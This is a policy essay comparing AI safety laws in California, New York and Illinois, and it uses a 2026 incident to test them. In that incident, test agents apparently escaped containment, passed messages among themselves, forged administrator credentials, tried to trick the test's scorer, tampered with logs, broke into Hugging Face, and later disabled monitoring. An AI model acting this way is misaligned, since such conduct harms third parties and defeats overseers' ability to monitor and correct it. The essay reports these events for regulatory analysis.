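An approval step needs officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and California had no agency that could. While SB 53 still assigned incident reports to the attorney general, the state Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight new attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. That was a reasonable team for reading reports and suing companies, but it could not have decided whether Heron was safe to release.

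This is a strong reason to delay a licence, but a weaker one for never creating it. States hire experts when a law requires their work, and the first draft of SB 1047 would have set up a division funded by fees on developers. California could also have relied on federal testers or outside laboratories. Each option would have taken time, and a new agency would have had to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

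The lack of standards was a harder problem, because an agency needs a pass mark to refuse a licence fairly. If one test found that Heron gave a novice useful advice on growing a virus and another found that it did not, officials would have had no settled rule for choosing between them. The Legislature allowed more than four years for auditing to mature, even though auditors would only have checked whether a company followed its own plan, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe enough.

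These are the best practical arguments against an approval step in 2025, but they don't explain why California lacks one, because the Legislature never had such a proposal to consider. Wiener had ruled out licensing before the veto, and his critics spent 2025 trying to narrow a disclosure bill.

The practical arguments don't justify all the late cuts either. A developer can report the theft of its model weights without help from a state laboratory. It could also report that Heron had crossed a danger threshold by applying its own threshold to its own test results. These duties would have burdened developers little and given the state early warning of trouble. Opponents' more relevant complaint about incident reports in general was that a developer cannot track what strangers do with an open-weight model. The Legislature could have met that objection by limiting the duty to copies the developer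 controlled, as SB 1047 had done.

### Whether the compromise was worth it

Supporters could point out that the alternative was probably no law at all, and that SB 53 at least made large developers' published promises binding. According to Transformer, published plans may also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues over harm from a model. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, thought compulsory reports on biological risks would lead few Americans to trust AI companies more, but said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

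A promise is worth little if the company can rewrite it, as SB 53 allows, but the company must give its reasons in public. Doing so may embarrass the company and will at least alert legislators. This is a modest gain over a purely voluntary system, and it depends on somebody noticing.

Critics had most reason to regret the loss of outside checks. Transformer wrote that without audits, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify" and would depend largely on insiders willing to speak up. The September amendments then reduced the number of insiders the law protects. The July text would have protected an outside tester who saw Heron's developer conceal a failed test, but SB 53 as enacted does not.

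The audits would not have started until 2030, so a later Legislature could restore them before any were missed. But in the meantime, a fixed date would have given auditors a reason to enter the business and developers a reason to write plans that an outsider could check.

Wiener may also have conceded more than he had to. In his veto message, Newsom had called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, which left room for a tougher law than SB 53. He might also have signed a version with audits in 2030 or a duty to report stolen weights. Wiener had to guess how strict a bill Newsom would sign, and he had guessed wrong with SB 1047.

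## The same choice in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban and adopt most of SB 53's wording. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also lacks a ban but requires outside audits. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

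### The bill New York's legislature passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Their March 2025 draft closely resembled SB 1047 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It would have banned risky releases, required yearly outside audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. A company planning its first large model would have had to publish a safety protocol before training.

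New York's legislature dropped the audits, the whistleblower protections and the duty that applied before training from the RAISE Act, and passed a shorter bill on 12 June. The Carnegie Endowment attributes a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly audit among the Act's requirements, but the text that passed doesn't require one.

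The release ban survived in the text that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed, which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included real use inside the company. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

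The attorney general could have sought an injunction or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no one had been harmed. SB 1047 had reserved its largest fines for violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently, so New York's bill was stricter in this respect.

The passed ban was weaker in another respect. When a criminal used a model to hurt people, the harm counted only if the criminal's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer had done. If Heron's safeguards failed to block one in ten requests for help with a pathogen, an attack would be foreseeable, but the company could argue that no particular attack was probable. The March draft had required only that the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The passed ban would therefore have worked better against models that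 might do damage by themselves than against models that might help terrorists.

Even so, the developer could have released Heron without anyone's approval. It would have had to publish a redacted protocol before release and send copies to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, but it would not have had to wait for a reply.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor signs the original, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill with the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its text with that of California's SB 53. On 9 December 2025, she sent back a version that crossed out the entire original and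 substituted a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

Lawmakers won a few concessions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new oversight office and a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

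The second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it.

| | March 2025 draft | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
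| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model's weights | Report if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | The same | Report only if someone dies or is injured |
| Maximum fine | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Attorney general could seek one | The same | No provision |

The deadline for reporting safety incidents stayed at 72 hours, but it now applies to far fewer events. The amended Act copies SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, so a developer does not have to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. A spokesman for Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator had written the original provision to close this loophole in California's law.

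The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She did not sign the amendments until 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York therefore appears to have had a release ban in force for eight days.

The amended Act also requires large frontier developers to register with the state, but not to get its approval for their models. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Act does not let the office reject one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

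The new office, in the Department of Financial Services, may matter more. It can write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements, whereas Cal OES mainly receives reports. The Act does not expressly let the office set minimum safety standards. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a New York State Senate bill that would require such standards "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A companion Senate bill would require yearly outside verification.

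### Hochul's reasons and the pressure on her

Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That was a fair criticism of the ban. The legislature had not explained how much risk was unreasonable or which safeguards were "appropriate", and a developer could have been fined $10 million for guessing wrong.

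She responded by deleting the ban, though she could have asked for a clearer one. The amended Act is more specific about the subjects a safety framework must cover, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Vagueness also does not explain why she cut the maximum fines by 90%, or why she replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue, since a company's spending on computing is no vaguer than its revenue.

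The technology industry had pressed for changes since the summer. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto the bill, according to the National Law Review. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress did the same. Axios reported that other companies asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent over $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York.

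The super PAC Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, a candidate for Congress, the same week Hochul proposed her rewrite. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," an anonymous source told Lapowsky, but that is a guess. Hochul had fundraising help from both sides. Bores co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. According to the San Francisco Public Press, she also raised money in San Francisco with help from Tech:NYC's president and Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed SB 1047. Her spokeswoman said that donations had no effect on her decisions.

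Gounardes is a better witness, because he took part in the negotiations. He told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. But lobbying does not fully explain the text she chose. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. She was probably also drawn to a finished law that another governor had signed and that the largest developers already had to obey. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

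### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois House passed Senate Bill 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the Daily Herald, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue from SB 53, along with its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Developers must publish a report with each new model, report incidents and protect certain whistleblowers. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement like the one New York requires. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.

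Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that they be read on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audits a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

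The auditor checks whether the company follows the law's rules on frameworks, published reports and truthful statements, but does not decide whether a model is safe. If Heron's developer had promised only one easy biological test, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran it but could not require a harder one. The auditor could also compare the published summary with the full results, which nobody outside the company can routinely do under SB 53.

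A bad audit would not stop a release, and the law does not ban risky releases. Heron could also reach customers months before the next audit. The law does punish a large developer that fails to have an audit done. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois legislators also planned for federal regulation. A developer may comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state law, but only if that standard requires comparable audits. California's equivalent clause covers only incident reporting.

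| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on risky release | No | No | No |
| Outside verification | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

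All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

### How much the pattern proves

The New York case is strong evidence that resistance to a release ban was not unique to Newsom. Both legislatures passed a ban. Newsom vetoed California's, and Hochul removed New York's even though she had much less of the AI industry to lose.

New York's legislators also had no California disclosure law to use as a model when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, because Wiener had not yet added published safety plans to SB 53. By December, SB 53 was law, and Hochul could use its disclosure requirements in place of the RAISE Act's ban.

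It is misleading to count the three laws as three separate judgements in favour of disclosure, because the later two borrowed from earlier ones. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions transplanted into New York's law matched California's text by about 95%. Illinois then drew on both laws. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators may have copied SB 53 because they agreed with that argument, because companies would find it hard to object to duties they already had, or both.

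Illinois shows that a state could copy the model and still strengthen it. The unanimous House vote suggests that audits were politically possible by 2026, even though California had dropped them the year before. The vote provides little evidence about whether a release ban could pass, because the bill did not contain one.

The comparison also cannot separate the merits of disclosure from the pressures on all three states. They were regulating the same few developers, and Andreessen Horowitz and its allies had campaigned in both California and New York. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. Hochul proposed her rewrite two days before the order, but after Trump had said he would sign it. Illinois added its audits seven months after the order, so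 the threat of federal challenges did not deter every new duty, but it may have discouraged a ban.

The laws are even weaker evidence about licensing, because neither governor had to decide whether the state should approve models before their release. No version of the RAISE Act required such approval, and neither did the bill that Illinois enacted. Hochul rejected a standard of conduct that a court would have enforced, while the bill Pritzker signed never included one.

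## The Hugging Face intrusion tested against both texts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but the state said the intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, but it is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the intrusion.

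### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the intrusion on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking because it was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

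OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first signs of trouble to May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages during a training run on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

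OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage. It repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The agents were online again by 8 July and running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also entered an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

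Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, also names Google. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed cases of agents exceeding their instructions on federal government websites.

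### SB 53's requirement of injury or enormous damage

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the intrusion does not fit any of them.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's August account mentions neither stolen weights nor injuries.

The intrusion more closely fits the category of harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. SB 53's list of such risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm must also include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and five datasets and the cost of repairs fall far short of either threshold.

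Loss of control of a model is the most natural description of what happened, and OpenAI now warns of "loss-of-control incidents". SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The bill's July 2025 wording, which included loss of property, might have required one, since Hugging Face had private data taken and presumably paid for the clean-up.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

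The fourth definition does not require injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Most of what the agents did was breaking in rather than deception. But OpenAI's timeline records that they forged administrator credentials on one of its own systems, which is deceptive because it misrepresents who is asking for access. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also found that agents tried to trick the test's scorer and tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI could answer that the agents were cheating on a test and were not trying to escape supervision.

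The definition excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed this test to see whether models could attack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so on a narrow reading the exclusion does not apply. On a broader reading it does, because a company that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack has invited it to defeat security controls of every kind. That reading would exempt some of the most dangerous testing developers do, but not the messages and internet access in May, which happened during training.

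The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which suggests an increased risk. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did limited damage, and SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer that already considered its model a serious hacking threat could argue that the episode had only confirmed this.

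The state's position is therefore defensible, but an official who read the fourth definition broadly could have reached the opposite conclusion. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

A later episode fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

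SB 53 might also have applied through OpenAI's own framework, which has to address internal use. If OpenAI had promised to monitor tests like this one but had not, it would have broken the law even if little damage followed. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made a similar accusation about a later release. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments covering loss of control but had not published such assessments for its Astra models.

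### When SB 1047 would have required a report

SB 1047's definition of a safety incident fits the intrusion much more easily. The definition included a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack test software, but they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's controls failed repeatedly. The bill did not require injury or deception, and it covered internal testing.

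The remaining condition was that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million in damage from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision. A prudent lawyer would have told OpenAI to report, because for several days hundreds of agents with advanced hacking skills held stolen credentials and shared their discoveries while nobody at the company was directing them. OpenAI could still have argued that agents hunting for test answers were nowhere near causing such damage.

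The harder question is when, because SB 1047's 72 hours, unlike SB 53's 15 days, could have started before OpenAI was sure that an incident had happened. These are the deadlines if each event had been enough to start the clock:

| Event at OpenAI | Report due under SB 1047 | Report due under SB 53, if reportable |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a tool flags suspicious activity by agents | 30 June | 12 July |
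| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: an alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

By 20 July the duty under SB 1047 would have been fairly clear. The case for 5 July is weaker but serious, because by then agents had gained administrator access to an internal system and reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The 27 June alert alone was probably too ambiguous to connect with a catastrophe.

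A report on 8 July would have given the attorney general three days' warning before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, while a report on 23 July would have come too late. His office could hardly have assessed the danger and persuaded a judge to stop the tests in three days. The earlier report would more likely have helped by requiring someone senior at OpenAI to find out what had happened before signing it. That person might have learned what the internal team had seen in May.

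SB 1047 would have made a larger difference to what the state knew about other incidents. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The state also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Not all of these losses of control would have met SB 1047's definition, but OpenAI would have had to judge each one within days and send the serious ones to the attorney general without waiting for a subpoena.

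More reports would also have meant more work for the state. *Trust but Verify*, the study Ziosi worked on, says California still has to decide how to triage information about incidents. If every leading developer had sent dozens of reports, an office without technical staff might have overlooked the important ones.

### What SB 1047 would have done to prevent it

SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to protect its models before training began, but mainly against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The security clause did not clearly cover protecting other people's computers from a model, which was the protection needed in the Hugging Face intrusion. The attorney general would have had to rely on the broader duty to take reasonable care over other appropriate precautions.

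OpenAI would have struggled on that point, because leaving a suitable safeguard off looks careless. It already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its defence, OpenAI could have pointed to the other developers' breakouts, because SB 1047 would have required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. If all of them contained their agents badly, that comparison would have favoured OpenAI.

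The stricter pre-release duties would probably not have applied, because they exempted reasonable evaluation and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. The attorney general might have argued that the evaluation stopped being reasonable once OpenAI resumed it after the outage without better monitoring. That is a good argument, though no court has considered one like it.

The bill's text is also awkward for its supporters, because it required the sort of test that checks whether a model can carry out cyberattacks but did not specify how well a developer had to contain the model during the test.

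The shutdown requirement would have given OpenAI little technical capability it lacked. The company could already stop the tests, and it later deactivated the prototype. But for weeks, nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood that this was necessary, and the ability to shut down the agents would not have revealed the intrusion. Shutting them down would also not by itself have cancelled the credentials they had stolen.

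But SB 1047 would also have bound OpenAI to its own written conditions for a shutdown. If its protocol had called for a shutdown whenever agents got around the limits on their internet access, the staff on call on 27 June would have had an instruction to apply, and managers could not lawfully have resumed testing in July while agents were still getting online. After the intrusion, OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under SB 1047, OpenAI might have written a rule like this or a much weaker one.

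SB 1047 would have been more useful after the intrusion. Its largest fines applied only to violations that caused harm or theft, and the taking of data from Hugging Face would probably have met that condition. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, since a covered model costs over $100 million in computation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, would still have had to prove the violation. He has instead sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", an allegation that would also have suited a claim under SB 1047.

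### Wiener's claim

Wiener said in September that Newsom should have signed the original bill, according to Pho. Two months later, voters elected Wiener to the congressional seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

The best answer to Wiener is that the intrusion exposed a failure to notice what the model was doing, and SB 1047 did not expressly require developers to monitor a model under test. OpenAI also disclosed the intrusion within two days of the decisive alert, faster than either law would have required from that date. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. A defender of the veto could add that the state can fix the reporting gap by rewriting one definition in SB 53, without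 SB 1047's ban on risky releases, which would not have applied to this test.

That answer is convincing on prevention but less so on disclosure. OpenAI quickly admitted an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, but the state's figures suggest that it was less forthcoming about other losses of control. Wiener has good grounds to say that California would have been entitled to know more. He cannot show that Hugging Face would have been safe, though a written shutdown rule might have protected it in early July.

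The reporting gap results partly from the veto and partly from the narrower wording Wiener accepted in 2025, which requires bodily injury. The veto did not oblige anyone to include that requirement.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". A year earlier, it had wanted the state to defer to European and federal arrangements. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to SB 53.

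OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This goes further than SB 1047 on monitoring, and it addresses the failure that let the agents reach Hugging Face. Its definition of an incident is narrower, which fits the attack on Hugging Face almost perfectly but would leave out much of what came before and after. In May the agents were passing messages inside OpenAI's own systems, and between 13 and 19 July they took over one of its research clusters. Neither event necessarily involved a third party's secrets. A rule limited to third parties could therefore miss the early signs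 that would give a developer time to act.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the view of Darren Kimura, a technology company's chief executive, that large developers may be able to absorb the cost of such rules while their competitors cannot. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work, used a meaningful amount of computing power and delayed its research. It had already required monitoring of its own training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools, so a law requiring the same would cost it little extra but might cost a rival a great deal.

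The weight of this objection depends on who would have to comply. If the Legislature kept SB 53's revenue threshold for the new duties, it would exempt small companies, but also a well-funded laboratory with few sales and a model just as able to break into other companies' computers. Extending the duties to every frontier developer would close that gap but hurt competition somewhat, though a company that can pay for more than 10^26 training operations is not a small business in the usual sense. The Legislature could also require monitoring only for models with advanced hacking abilities, which would spare most smaller developers and still cover the kind of test that went wrong in July.

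## California's 2026 proposals for a shutdown power and outside verification

Four weeks after OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, Newsom asked state officials what one might contain. They answered on 18 November 2026 with recommendations that go further than SB 1047 in several respects, though none is law yet. In September, Newsom had signed two more modest laws about the people who check AI models, but neither requires developers to have their models checked.

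### Two laws about auditors

SB 813, by Senator McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organizations, outside bodies with the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether models comply with state law. The bill also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

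Heron's developer could hire both a certified organization and a registered auditor, or neither. The organization might test how much Heron helps a novice grow a virus, and then recommend a better filter. The auditor might check whether the developer had run the tests it promised in its frontier AI framework.

A developer might hire an outside verifier anyway, to reassure hospitals or insurers. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits from 2028, and California's registry could help them find a suitable firm.

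The two laws will take time to have any effect. Newsom's order of 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations and 1 December 2027 to start carrying out the law on auditors. If the Legislature made verification compulsory early in 2027, there might be no certified organization to do it.

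### The September order

In the same order, Newsom told the agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organizations inside their laboratories, for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers produce under SB 53;
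- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would test on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model, including the recent ones.

Newsom cited as reasons apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also repeated the boast from his veto message that most of the world's leading AI companies are in California.

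The order instructed only state agencies, so it did not change the duties of Heron's developer. Kuang described it as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. That is true of the shutdown switch and the wider incident reports, but SB 1047 would have required yearly audits rather than auditors stationed in the laboratory.

Under the second proposal, a verification organization would have decided which standards were adequate, so a private body could have both set the standards and judged compliance with them. The November recommendations gave the job of setting standards to the state.

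The Government Operations Agency prepared the proposals after consulting Cal OES and four outside advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The advisers were Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies how to design regulation for AI; and Rob Reich of Stanford, who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. The agency had about eight weeks to produce its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, while the group that Newsom convened after the veto had taken more than eight months.

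### Who could order a shutdown

People have used "kill switch" for two things. In SB 1047 it meant a technical capability that the developer would build and control. The November recommendations include that capability and add a power for the state to order its use.

Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. They would also need verified plans for containing a model that went wrong. If a company refused to contain such a model, state officials could order an immediate shutdown, according to the Lost Coast Outpost.

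The Governor of California's November announcement assigns this power to "the state" and limits it to emergencies. It does not specify which official would give the order, what evidence that official would need, or which court would review the order. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), praised the full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers. A bill would have to turn that guidance into exact rules.

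Suppose agents running on Heron break into a hospital's network, and the developer insists that it has fixed the fault. An official with the power to shut down a model could stop Heron the same afternoon, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a judge. But a complete shutdown might also cut off other hospitals that use Heron for ordinary work. The Legislature would have to decide whether the official could stop only the agents, and how soon the developer could challenge the order.

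Courts would probably accept a hearing held after the shutdown, since they have long allowed officials to seize contaminated food first and hear the owner's objections later. A loosely worded trigger would be harder to defend. Anthropic complained in 2024 that SB 1047's injunctions could lead to overreach, and those at least required a judge's agreement.

The shutdown power would also be useless if officials did not understand that something was wrong, as OpenAI's leaders did not during the July intrusion. The recommendations address this by expanding the list of reportable incidents and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. If the 48 hours had started when OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the state would have had a report by 7 July, four days before the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, but it would still have needed someone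 able to understand what the report meant.

Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, an order to a developer would not reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

### What outsiders would verify, and when

Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. SB 53 requires no outside check before release. An outside tester present during training might have asked questions in May, when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages.

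The state would also set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. Heron's developer might then have to run a demanding biological test even if it had not promised one in its framework.

It is less clear who would have to meet the standards. The September order concerned large frontier developers, but the November announcement refers to "all AI companies". Read literally, that includes a start-up with a small chatbot for restaurants. Newsom may well want a wide scope, since he complained in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored small models. But a wide scope would bring back the objections start-ups raised in 2024.

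The recommendations also address auditors' incentives. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories in order to keep working with them. The report therefore proposes that California license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of any that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies could not choose lenient ones.

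So California would license the verifiers, but the announcement does not propose licensing the models. It also does not say that a release would need an official's approval, or what would happen if a model failed its tests. Suppose a verifier finds that people can easily remove Heron's safeguards. If the developer only had to publish that finding, verification would be a stronger form of disclosure. If the developer could not release Heron until the verifier was satisfied, verification would be very close to an approval requirement, with a private organization making the decision.

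There may also be too few people to do the work. SB 53's abandoned audits were set to start in 2030 partly because of a shortage of auditors, and testing models at every stage is a bigger and harder job than those audits.

### A cap on AI that builds AI

The most novel recommendation would let the state cap the development and use of recursively self-improving AI systems. The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

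SB 1047 barely covered this subject. Developers would have had to address some of the risks in their protocols, but the state could not have limited the practice.

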